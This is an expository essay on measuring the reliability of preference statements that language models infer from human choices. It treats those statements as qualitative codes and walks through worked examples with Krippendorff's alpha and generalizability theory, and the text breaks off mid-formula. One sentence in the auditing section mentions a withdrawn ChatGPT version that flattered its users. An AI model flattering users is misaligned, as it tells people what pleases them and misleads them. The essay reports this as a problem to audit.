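# Measuring the Reliability of Human Preferences Inferred by Language Models

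## How language models infer preferences, and why the results can be treated as codes

Preference inference means working out what a person or group likes from their behavior, such as which of two answers they pick, how they write, and what they ask for in conversation. Researchers and companies now give much of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads a record of the behavior and writes its conclusion as a preference statement, a sentence such as "prefers shorter replies" or "dislikes clarifying questions". Anyone can read, dispute or delete a preference statement, which nobody can do with the numerical weights inside an ordinary recommendation system.

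However, a second run of the same model on the same record may produce a different sentence, and even a sentence that every run produces may be wrong about the person. Social scientists face both problems when they interpret interviews. They attach short labels, called codes, to passages of text, and they have developed ways to check whether two readers attach the same labels, such as Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient of agreement that allows for chance. These methods apply to preference statements to the extent that the statements work like codes, which depends on how the models produce them.

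### Ten choices between two replies

Suppose a person asks a chatbot ten questions. Each time, the chatbot shows two replies and the person picks the one they prefer. In nine of the pairs, one reply is clearly shorter, and the person picks the shorter reply in seven of those nine. In the tenth pair, the replies are about the same length. A language model reads the ten pairs and the person's choices, and concludes that the person "prefers shorter replies".

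Each of the ten items is a comparison, and a collection of such comparisons is called pairwise preference data. Developers gather this data in bulk to train models towards the replies that people choose and to rank models against one another. The best-known training technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Research on preference statements often uses three public collections. AlpacaEval has 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the replies of two models, has released tens of thousands of comparisons. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations between 21 models and people from many countries, often on contentious subjects.

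*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a comparison does not include the reason for the choice. The person in the example may have wanted brevity. They may equally have wanted the answer in the first line, or a reply without bulleted lists, and short replies often have both of those properties too.

### What the statements are for

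Inferred preferences can be used for auditing. A model trained on human choices learns the traits those choices favor, and its developers may find out late. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) recall that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and that flawed personality training later made OpenAI models talk too much about goblins. Their toolkit checks a list of traits against people's choices and scores each trait from −1 to 1, where zero means that the trait is no help in predicting the choice. In general Chatbot Arena data, "more verbose" scores 0.16 and "more concise" −0.09. The person with the ten choices differs from that crowd, and an assistant trained on the crowd's choices would tend to give them more text than they want.

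*Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) presents a personalisation system that writes a paragraph about each user and places it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A typical paragraph opens with "This user prefers concise, action-oriented responses with minimal hedging". Errors matter more here than in an audit, because the paragraph shapes every later reply and therefore what the user reacts to.

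The statements can also serve as training principles. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges replies by a written list of principles called a "constitution". People normally write this list by hand, but a developer could instead derive it from choices people have already made. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) argues for basing the constitution on people's reasons and values, and compares the result with one derived from choices. When participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set.

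### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

Much of the later work starts from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI) (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which treats the problem as compression. Given a set of comparisons, ICAI looks for at most *n* principles from which a language model can reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

First, a model receives the chosen and rejected replies from one comparison and generates a few rules to explain the choice. Each rule has at most ten words and begins "Select the response that". By default, the model does this twice per comparison, with two different prompts. One prompt covers only bad traits, because a single prompt did not reliably produce both good and bad ones. If each prompt produces three rules, ten comparisons yield sixty candidates, many of which will be near-duplicates, such as "is more concise", "gets to the point"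 and "avoids unnecessary detail".

ICAI then reduces the number of candidates. An embedding model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts the candidates into *k* groups. ICAI keeps one candidate from each group at random, so the wording it keeps depends partly on chance. The researcher sets how fine the groups are by choosing *k*.

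A model then tests the remaining candidate principles on every comparison. It receives the two replies, but not the person's choice, and returns a vote of "A", "B" or "None" for each principle. Across the ten comparisons, "prefers shorter replies" produces nine votes for the shorter reply and one "None", and seven of the nine votes match the person's choice. Clifford and colleagues define coverage as the share of comparisons to which a principle applies, here 9 out of 10. They define accuracy as the share of covered comparisons in which the vote matches the choice, here 7 out of 9, or 78%.

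ICAI then drops any principle that applies to less than a tenth of the data (the default threshold), ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few, usually five. "Prefers shorter replies" scores 7 − 2 = 5. A principle that applied to only two comparisons and got both right would score 2 and rank lower.

Finally, a model uses the finished constitution to predict choices. A fair test uses held-out comparisons, which played no part in writing the principles. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of held-out choices that the model predicts correctly. On AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others.

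They also tried something close to the ten-choice example, writing a three-principle constitution for each of two Chatbot Arena users, who had made 9 and 12 choices. There was too little data to hold any out, so they tested the constitutions on the same choices that had produced them. One version for the first user has a rule to prefer the response that "explains the joke's wordplay clearly" and another to prefer the one that gets the timeline of the Beatles right. The rules are this specific partly because the prompt for this experiment forbade generic ones. Still, a rule about the Beatles can fit a person's past choices perfectly and be useless for their next question. The rules were broader in constitutions based on thirty comparisons in which a group of PRISM participants born in the same region had favoured one particular model. Those constitutions include a preference for replies that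 are "concise and to the point".

Clifford and colleagues usefully divide this pipeline into three roles. In discovery, a model proposes statements from the evidence. In application, a model decides whether a given statement applies to a comparison and which reply it favours. An executor then combines the votes into one predicted choice. In ICAI the executor is usually another language model that reads the whole list, which hides how it resolves conflicts between principles. They argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it doesn't specify which principle wins such a conflict. For example, a person's constitution might contain both "prefers shorter replies" and "prefers replies with worked examples", and a new question might bring a short reply without examples and a long one with several. A majority vote would end in a tie, a priority rule would follow whichever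 principle had the higher accuracy, and a language model would choose by criteria that aren't in the list.

### Sparse features, and what a dataset can measure

ICAI asks a language model for reasons at the start, while *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does so later. Its method, WIMHF, first subtracts the embedding of one reply from that of the other, which gives a list of numbers representing how the replies differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features that nobody specified in advance, using only about four of them for any one pair.

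WIMHF uses a language model only to name the features. For each feature, the model reads five pairs of replies in which the feature is especially strong and writes a phrase describing how the replies differ, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the phrase by marking which reply in each of 300 other pairs has more of the described property. If its marks do not correlate significantly with the feature's values, WIMHF discards the description.

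The last step brings in the human choices, through a logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma x)$$

Here $y=1$ means that the person chose reply A, $z_j$ is the value of feature *j*, $x$ is the difference in word count between the replies, and $\sigma$ is the function that converts any number into a probability. The coefficient $\beta_j$ gives the feature's relation to the choice when length is held constant. This control makes sense because length influences choices in many datasets and would otherwise distort the other coefficients. It also means that WIMHF would treat the ten choices quite differently from ICAI. A preference for short replies would appear in $\gamma$, the term that the method sets aside, and the findings would include only what length could not explain.

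WIMHF distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones, which ICAI does not. It can do so because it extracts features from the replies alone, before using the choices. Movva and colleagues call these features measurable preferences. They are the ways in which the two replies differ, and hence the only preferences that the dataset could reveal. Expressed preferences are the measurable preferences that predict the choices. If both replies in every pair take a secular view, or both take a traditional one, no number of comparisons will show which view people favour. Likewise, if the chatbot in the example had always produced two replies of equal length, the ten choices could not have shown whether the person preferred brevity, and the absence of a statement about length would not mean that the person was indifferent to it.

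Two datasets show how much this depends on how the replies were generated. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came independently from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies with deliberately diverse values, and these differ in substance, such as whether they mention environmental issues or offer practical steps.

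The largest expressed preference that Movva and colleagues report for Chatbot Arena is a dislike of refusals. A reply that refuses has a predicted win rate 31 points lower, and the reply that beat it often contained unsafe material. They reversed the choice in the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. An auditor who can trace a statement back to particular comparisons can therefore correct the data as well as describe it.

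### A user's own writing, and conversations

Language models can also infer preferences from texts that a user has written, such as emails and summaries. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called PROSE. The model attempts the same task as the user, compares its text with theirs, and revises its description of their preferences to bring its next attempt closer. It repeats this for up to five rounds. It then splits the description into components such as "use emojis" and scores each one against relevant earlier texts by the same user, from −2 (clearly contradicts) to +2 (clearly exhibits). Components with a low average score are removed. This step removed statements like "include personal details about characters", which suited only one passage.

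An earlier method, CIPHER, learned from users' edits to a model's draft. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give an example of how edits can mislead. A model wrongly assumes that a user likes a question-and-answer format and summarises an article about hot dogs that way. The user, who wants a text for young children, simplifies the words but leaves the questions in place, so the edited text seems to confirm a preference that the user never had. PROSE avoids this problem because the user and the model write separately. However, the "users" in its main tests were GPT-4o acting on assigned preferences, so those tests measure how well PROSE recovers instructions that a language model was following.

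In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. From a week of traffic, they kept 308,210 conversations that called for judgement more than for facts. A Claude model then extracted the values in each as short labels, such as "intellectual curiosity". The study focused mainly on the chatbot's values and found 3,307 of them. Huang, Durmus and colleagues clustered these into a hierarchy of 266, 26 and finally 5 groups, then edited some of the group names by hand.

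The team also collected 2,483 human values, under a much stricter rule. The model could infer Claude's values from what Claude chose to suggest, but it could record a person's values only if the person had openly stated them, a restriction the team adopted for privacy. Suppose someone choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion mentions the difference in cost and says that the event should strengthen family bonds. The model could record "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity". More than half of the conversations contained no human value under this rule. It would also exclude "prefers shorter replies" in the ten-choice example, because the person never said so.

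### The vocabulary of qualitative coding

Qualitative research works with non-numerical material, such as interviews, diaries and open survey answers. *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor*, a methods guide, defines a code as a key idea, expressed in a word or short phrase, that helps to organise segments of data. The segment that receives a code is called the unit, and whoever assigns the code is called the coder. A codebook lists each code with its definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and an example from the data.

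Researchers usually develop codebooks from the material they are coding. The tutorial *Team-Based Analysis of Large-Scale Qualitative Data* describes teams who study text-message polls of young people. At least two members independently read about 100 answers to a question and note recurring ideas, then the team agrees on shared concepts and writes the definitions. Language models already do some of this work. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), a human coder supplies labelled examples, and a language model extracts codes from 2,000 question-and-answer pairs and groups the codes into themes. The coder and the model then revise the result in repeated rounds.

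All four methods have parts that correspond to these terms:

| Method | Unit | Code | Codebook | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAI | A comparison | A principle | The constitution | The model that votes |
| WIMHF | The difference between two replies | A named feature | The features with descriptions that passed the check | The autoencoder, with a model to supply names |
| PROSE | A text by the user | A component, such as "use emojis" | The components stored for that user | The model that scores components against texts |
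| Values in the Wild | A conversation | A value label | The hierarchy of values (for the chatbot's values only) | The model that extracts labels |

Preference inference most resembles qualitative coding in how it divides the work into discovery and application. Discovery corresponds to the first reading, when researchers let codes emerge from the material, and application to the later pass, when they apply the codebook to all of it. Testing one stage does not test the other. For example, two models might vote identically on "prefers shorter replies" even if neither would have come up with that sentence from the ten comparisons. Most of the tools that qualitative researchers use to measure agreement apply to the second pass.

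Unlike a qualitative researcher's codebook, a constitution lists principles without definitions, exclusions or examples. "Shorter" might mean fewer words, fewer points or less padding, and each model that applies the principle has to interpret it. Qualitative researchers may keep a rare code because it captures something important, whereas ICAI keeps principles that predict choices and discards rare ones by default.

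### Where the analogy strains

A code describes material. If a researcher attaches "mentions cost" to an interview answer, a colleague can check the code by reading the answer. "The chosen reply is shorter" is a code in this sense, and anyone can check it by counting the words. "Prefers shorter replies" is a further claim about a person, and the ten comparisons can't settle it because it also covers replies the person has never seen.

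Findeis and colleagues write that their principles correlate with people's choices, but that they cannot claim to reconstruct anyone's reasoning, and that quite different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. The ICAI software displays a warning to that effect whenever it produces a constitution. For example, one constitution from AlpacaEval includes the principle "Select the response that includes redundant information". This may accurately describe the replies that won, but it is hard to believe that the annotators were looking for redundancy.

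Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, emphasis on sustainability lowers a reply's predicted win rate by 34 points. When they read the comparisons, they saw that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators seem to have rejected these replies for being irrelevant. From the win rate alone, a model could easily write "dislikes environmental messages", even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left.

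Even inferring a preference from a topic requires caution. *Deep Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for a desktop assistant with the rule "Do not treat a recurring application, domain, or task as a preference". If all ten questions had been about Python, the code "Python" would be correct for every unit, but "prefers Python" might still be false, since the person may have a job that requires it.

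Some researchers avoid the leap by coding what people say they want. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) collected 750 short justifications that people wrote while making pairwise choices, and coded a sample of 150 with a language model's help. The codes there describe statements of reasons, which puts them much nearer to ordinary qualitative work. (The title is a reminder that people's accounts of themselves can be wrong as well.)

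A preference statement also has a direction, which many codes lack. "Length" would be a suitable code for nine of the ten comparisons, but it would not predict any of the choices. "Prefers longer replies" and "prefers shorter replies" apply to the same nine comparisons and predict opposite choices in each. Qualitative researchers can add a direction to their codes when they need one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) coded 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave, marking each value 1 if the person asked for it, −1 if they asked for its opposite and 0 if the mention was mixed or unclear. The signs were necessary because some people wanted things, such as guardrails, that others rejected.

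Datasets differ in the same way. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes make a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Two coders who both report that humour matters to a group may still disagree about whether the group likes or dislikes jokes.

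## What reliability means when the coder is a language model

Measuring agreement between two coders requires deciding what counts as a second coder. This is easy with people, because a colleague can independently apply the same codebook to the same interviews and the team can compare the results. With a language model there are more options. Researchers can run the same model again, switch to another model, shuffle the comparisons, reword the prompt or collect new comparisons. Each of these may change an inferred preference such as "prefers shorter replies", and for a different reason. Calling an inferred preference reliable therefore means little without saying under which kind of repetition it stayed the same.

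### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a program for qualitative analysis, he defines stability as a coder's ability to get the same result when coding the same documents again. Reproducibility, which he also calls replicability, is the ability of different coders to code the same documents alike when working independently from the same instructions. Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard.

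Krippendorff treats stability as the weakest evidence of reliability and accuracy as the strongest. However, trusted standards for checking accuracy are rare, and where one exists there is little reason to code the material again, so he recommends testing reproducibility. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that coders should be common enough to find elsewhere, because the aim is to show that somebody else could do the work. A language model can fail this condition because a company may update or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the coding with it.

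The five repetitions fit this scheme as follows:

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Kind of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same model runs again | Model, prompt and evidence | Stability |
| The order of the evidence | Model, prompt and set of comparisons | Stability |
| The model | Prompt and evidence | Reproducibility |
| The wording of the prompt | Model, evidence and intended meaning | Reproducibility |
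| The sample of comparisons | Model, prompt and person | Reproducibility, in a wider sense than Krippendorff's |

A reworded prompt is hard to classify because Krippendorff requires identical instructions. Psychologists use the term parallel-forms reliability, and Zhicheng Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026) applies it to prompts that mean the same thing. Reliability across reworded prompts still seems closer to reproducibility than to stability, because the prompt is part of what defines the coder. Another researcher with the same question would write their own prompt and hope to get the same answer.

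Drawing a fresh sample of comparisons departs further from Krippendorff's definitions, which all keep the documents fixed. If ten new comparisons from the same person lead to a different statement, the model may have read both sets correctly, and the first ten may have been unusual. But a second researcher would normally collect their own evidence too, and a statement that held for only one set of ten would be of little use.

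None of the five repetitions tests accuracy. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model used what fans had written about an experience to estimate how they would rate it. Its repeated scores correlated at 0.992 and matched exactly 87% of the time, but they differed systematically from the fans' own ratings, and averaging could not remove the difference. The study concludes that a single scoring run is enough. That is fair for predicting what score this model would give tomorrow, but the figures don't show what score a different model would give.

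### What else can vary

The five repetitions miss many sources of variation. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, group the sources under five headings: how the researcher defines the code, how the prompt presents the material (including its order), which model reads it, how software extracts a label from the model's output, and how the researcher combines several outputs into one. In their demonstrations, such choices changed results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

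Some of the choices that look too trivial to report can change a model's answers. Baihan Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 models estimate depression from interviews, and tried 880 combinations of model, wording, answer format and other settings. Swapping the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically moved the share of people a model flagged as depressed by 21 percentage points. Running one of the models as a compressed file, with different software, changed about a fifth of its decisions. The letters are probably also a concern when a model is asked to vote "A" or "B" on a pair of replies.

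A stability figure is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word, so repeated runs are usually nearly identical. Suppose a model gives the vote "A" a probability of 51% and "B" 49%. At temperature zero it will vote "A" every time and look perfectly stable, but at temperature one, two runs would agree only about half the time. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that temperature zero hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

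### Separate figures for discovery and application

A researcher can repeat either discovery or application, and the two may give very different results. Suppose five runs of a model on the ten comparisons each produce one statement: "prefers shorter replies", "prefers the answer in the first line", "dislikes bulleted lists", "prefers plain prose" and "dislikes clarifying questions". Agreement in discovery is poor. The researcher then gives "prefers shorter replies" to all five runs and asks which reply it favours in each comparison. The runs agree on almost every comparison, because they only have to compare the lengths of the replies. If the researcher published only this second result, readers would see near-perfect reliability for a statement that only one of the five runs produced.

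Runs can also agree perfectly in discovery but disagree when they apply the preference they found. Every run might conclude that the person "prefers clearer replies", which a model can write about almost any set of choices. But "clearer" could mean simpler words, a better order or more headings, so the runs might disagree on half of the pairs when deciding which reply was clearer.

In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) built a study around this distinction. Eight models each wrote codebooks for six sets of workplace interviews, using the same 15 interviews from each set. Each model then applied its own codebooks to the whole collection three times, and also applied a shared set of codebooks written by one of the models. Any disagreement between models using a shared codebook must come from how they apply the codes, whereas models using their own codebooks may differ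 because of the codes, how they apply them, or both.

Individual models were fairly consistent when they repeated the application step, but their codebooks differed a lot, averaging from 15 to 25 codes depending on the model. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, the causes of workload, protected time, stress and overall sustainability. GPT-4.1 had only three codes, one of which covered fragmentation and switching between tasks. An analyst using GPT-4.1's codebook could count complaints about interruptions but would have no separate count for long hours. However, each model wrote only one codebook per set, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the models and how much would have appeared if a single model had written its codebook twice. The study therefore measures directly how reliably models apply codes, but shows only that the results varied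 when they discovered them.

This imbalance is understandable, because application is much easier to measure. It produces a table in which every row has the same comparisons and the same few possible votes, which is almost all you need to calculate a coefficient. Discovery produces lists of sentences that differ in length and wording, so somebody has to decide whether "dislikes padding" and "prefers shorter replies" are the same finding before anything can be counted.

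### Splitting the variation by source

Even within application, a single agreement figure combines two sources of disagreement. If two models vote differently after one run each, they may understand the statement differently, or one model's vote may have been close to a coin flip and could change on the next run. Krippendorff notes that measures of reproducibility always include both. Separating them requires varying both the model and the run, then estimating how much of the variation is associated with each.

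Generalizability theory separates the sources of error in a measurement. It comes from educational testing, where students may write essays on several topics and several raters may mark each essay. Older test theory treated a mark as a true score plus a single error term. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains how to divide that error by source. A first study estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from the students, the topics, the raters and their combinations. A second step uses these estimates to predict how dependable the marks would be with more topics or more raters. In his invented example, students' relative standing depends much more on the topic (a variance of 0.15) than on the rater (0.04), so adding a topic improves the test more than adding a rater.

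For preference statements, imagine that several models score a large set of comparisons from −3 to +3, according to how strongly "prefers shorter replies" favours reply A over reply B. Each comparison is an item. The variation in the scores then has three parts that matter here:

- V(item) is the variance between comparisons once the scores are averaged over all the models and runs one might have used. This is the part the researcher wants, since in some pairs reply A really is much shorter.
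- V(item × model) is the variance that arises because models place particular comparisons differently. One model may take "shorter" to mean fewer words and another may take it to mean fewer points, and they will part ways over a reply that makes a single point at great length.
- V(residual) is what is left, chiefly the changes from one run to the next.

If *m* models score every comparison *r* times each, and the researcher averages all the scores, the generalizability coefficient is:

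$$G=\frac{V(\text{item})}{V(\text{item})+\dfrac{V(\text{item}\times\text{model})}{m}+\dfrac{V(\text{residual})}{mr}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variance in the averaged scores that reflects the comparisons themselves. More runs shrink the residual term but not the V(item × model) term, which is not divided by *r*.

Suppose the variance is 0.50 for items, 0.30 for item × model and 0.20 for the residual. One run of one model then gives a reliability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20) = 0.50. Ten runs of that model give 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.02) = 0.61. Two runs of each of five models, also ten runs in total, give 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.06 + 0.02) = 0.86.

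| Models | Runs of each | Total runs | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |

With these variances, a single model's reliability could never exceed 0.625, even over a million runs. If the model takes "shorter" to mean fewer points, it will do so in every run, so averaging the runs does not remove the effect of that interpretation.

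The result also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Suppose a company uses only one model and just needs to know whether that model would score the comparisons the same way next month. The model's peculiar interpretation of "shorter" is then part of what the company is measuring, so V(item × model) counts as signal instead of error. For ten runs, the coefficient becomes 0.80 / 0.82, or 0.98. Brennan calls this treating a facet as fixed and warns that it raises the coefficient by narrowing the conclusion. The same ten runs can therefore support a reliability of 0.61 or 0.98, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which claim it supports.

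Messing treats models as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a population of models. That seems reasonable, since five models from a handful of companies are not a random sample. He still reports how much the choice of model matters. When three models judged the safety of chatbot replies, differences in how strict they were accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements about particular replies for another 17%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than half a percent. Compared with the usual single judge and single prompt, using three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running the full set of five prompts and three judges eight times cost 120 times the baseline and cut the error by only another 5%.

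His results also show why a larger dataset doesn't solve this problem. When one model judges every item, adding items narrows the usual confidence interval around that model's interpretation, but the error from having picked that model stays the same size. In his simulations, such intervals missed the true value more often as the sample grew.

Using more models does not always make the measurement reliable. In Baihan Lin's study, the choice of model explained 30% of the variance in depression scores, while stable differences between people explained 10.5%. Scores from a single model with one wording and one format had a dependability of 0.11. Averaging over 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised it only to 0.53.

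His coefficient is stricter than the one above, which ignores whether one model gives higher scores across the board. Ignoring this is harmless if the researcher only wants to rank the comparisons, but it matters when there is a cut-off. Two of Lin's models ranked people almost equally well, yet one would have flagged 24% of them and the other 80%. Inverse Constitutional AI uses such a cut-off when it requires a principle to have a minimum coverage. A model that more readily judges that a principle applies could keep one that a stricter model would discard, even if the two never voted for opposite replies.

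Both studies concern application, where the items exist before anyone scores them. Discovery could be studied the same way if a researcher pooled the statements from all runs, merged duplicates and, for each statement, scored each run 1 if it produced the statement and 0 if it didn't. A large V(item × model) would then mean that particular models consistently produce particular statements. But the pool would omit any preference that no run had stated, so the coefficient could be high even if every model missed the same preference.

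### Runs of one model are not independent coders

Agreement between coders is convincing because the coders are independent. Krippendorff warns that teams inflate their agreement figures when they choose close acquaintances as coders or let coders discuss the instructions. Ten runs of one model are far less independent than any acquaintances, since they share all of their training. Ten runs over ten comparisons therefore yield a hundred votes but far fewer independent judgements. Counting each vote as new evidence would be pseudoreplication, the statistical error of treating dependent observations as independent, which Zhicheng Lin lists among the common failures of research with language models.

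The objection is correct, so researchers should describe such results as within-model agreement and treat them only as evidence of stability. Repeated runs are still useful because they take little compute, and if a model does not reproduce its own statement, there is little point in testing whether other models would. Generalizability theory also accounts for the dependence between runs of the same model, because extra runs never reduce the error it attributes to the model itself.

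The theory handles dependence between different models less well, because they learn from much of the same text. If every model took bulleted replies to be shorter than they are, their scores would agree, and the formula would count the shared mistake as part of V(item), the signal. The 0.86 in the example was calculated on the assumption that the five models' errors are independent. To the extent that the models share errors, 0.86 is too high. Adding a sixth model of the same sort will not reveal the problem, but having a few human coders score a sample of the comparisons might.

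### People change their minds

Another objection is that some disagreement reflects real changes in people's preferences. A method that treats every difference as error will penalize a model for correctly detecting those changes. Even the people who label data for research may give different answers on different days. *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that studies regularly report how much annotators agree with one another, but rarely how much they agree with themselves over time.

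This complaint doesn't apply to most of the repetitions above. When the same model rereads the same ten comparisons, or another model reads them, or the prompt is reworded, the person's choices are already fixed, so any difference comes from the reading. The complaint does apply to fresh samples, especially ones taken months later, because a different statement could then reflect a new preference, an unlucky sample or an unstable model.

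A researcher can check in two ways whether a person's preferences changed between January and June. The first is to split each period's comparisons at random into two halves and infer preferences from each of the four halves separately. If the January halves disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the June halves, there is no evidence of a change. The second is to show the person some of the January pairs again in June, which measures the self-agreement that *Consistency is Key* recommends measuring. If the person now picks the longer reply in pairs where they previously picked the shorter one, the preference has probably changed, or was never firm.

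A better version of the complaint is about ambiguity rather than change. If half of the runs infer "prefers shorter replies" from the ten choices and half infer "prefers the answer in the first line", both inferences are defensible, and the runs disagree because the ten choices don't settle between them. Tuning the prompt until all the runs produced the same statement would be a mistake. But the ambiguity is a reason to measure and report the disagreement, because a single run would have given one of the two readings as the answer.

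### The reflexive objection

Some qualitative researchers reject agreement as a standard. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher builds themes through their own considered interpretation of the material. In a passage quoted by Glessmer (2026), they describe the researcher's subjectivity as a resource and reject the idea that coding can be accurate. On this view, we should expect two careful people with different histories to see different things in an interview, and a high agreement score may only show that they coded the obvious content. *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* lists intercoder reliability among the practices that researchers wrongly assume suit any method.

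*When Antibiotics Are Refused* (2026), a study of patients in Jordan, shows this in practice. A second researcher read six of the early transcripts and discussed them with the lead analyst. Where the two read a passage differently, the team used the difference to question its assumptions and redraw the boundaries of codes. They were not trying to verify the codes or reach a consensus, and the team calculated no agreement statistic.

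One reply is that preference statements are used differently from reflexive analyses. Readers of a reflexive analysis know that a particular person wrote it and can weigh it accordingly, but a preference statement in a system prompt usually takes effect without anyone weighing it. It is treated as a fact about the user, so it matters whether a different model would have written the opposite. Tamme and colleagues similarly recommend their tests for studies that deliberately use explicit codebooks, and say that reflexive analysis has other criteria.

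It would also be odd to defend an inconsistent model by appealing to reflexivity. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 419 researchers in all, argue in their statement *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* that reflexive qualitative analysis needs a subjective, positioned and reflexive researcher, and therefore a human one. If they are right, two runs of a model do not represent two perspectives, and reflexivity gives no reason to treat the difference between them as more than ordinary noise. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of their concerns but does not think these justify rejecting every use of AI. She distinguishes analysis led by an AI from analysis in which people keep the authority to interpret.

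The objection does identify a real danger in chasing agreement. A developer who keeps only the statements with the highest agreement will tend to end up with a list of things that are easy to count. "Prefers shorter replies" is easier to apply consistently than "prefers replies that treat them as an expert", but the second may be much closer to why the person chose as they did. The Jordanian team's habit of going back to the passages they read differently would help here too. If two models disagree about whether a reply treats the person as an expert, the developer can read that pair of replies, and may find that the statement needs a better definition and should not be discarded.

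## Krippendorff's alpha applied to preference statements

The simplest measure of agreement between two runs is the percentage of comparisons on which they give the same vote. If two runs apply "prefers shorter replies" to ten comparisons and match on eight, their percent agreement is 80%. But some matches would occur even if both runs voted at random, and percent agreement doesn't measure how many.

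Percent agreement depends partly on how many voting options there are. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two coders who choose at random agree half of the time with two categories, but only a third of the time with three. A researcher who allows only the votes A and B will therefore tend to get higher agreement than one who also allows N, for "not applicable". Percent agreement also depends on how common each vote is. Artstein and Poesio describe a set of utterances in which 95% are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two coders who assigned these labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the utterances, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

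### The formula and a worked example

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between coders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the runs never disagree, 0 if they disagree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they disagree more often than that.

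Suppose two runs apply "prefers shorter replies" to a new set of ten comparisons, several of which contain replies of similar length:

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A | A | B | N | N | A | B | N | A | N |
| Run 2 | A | A | B | N | A | A | B | N | N | N |

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts by counting coincidences, meaning pairs of votes on the same comparison. Each comparison goes into the count twice, once in each order, because neither run has priority over the other. Comparison 1 adds two A–A pairs. Comparison 5, where the runs differ, adds one N–A pair and one A–N pair. The full count is:

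| | A | B | N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| **B** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **N** | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

Votes like these are nominal data, which means that they are categories without an order, and any two votes either match or do not. For nominal data, the two disagreements are:

$$D_o=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c\neq k}o_{ck}\qquad\qquad D_e=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c\neq k}n_c\,n_k$$

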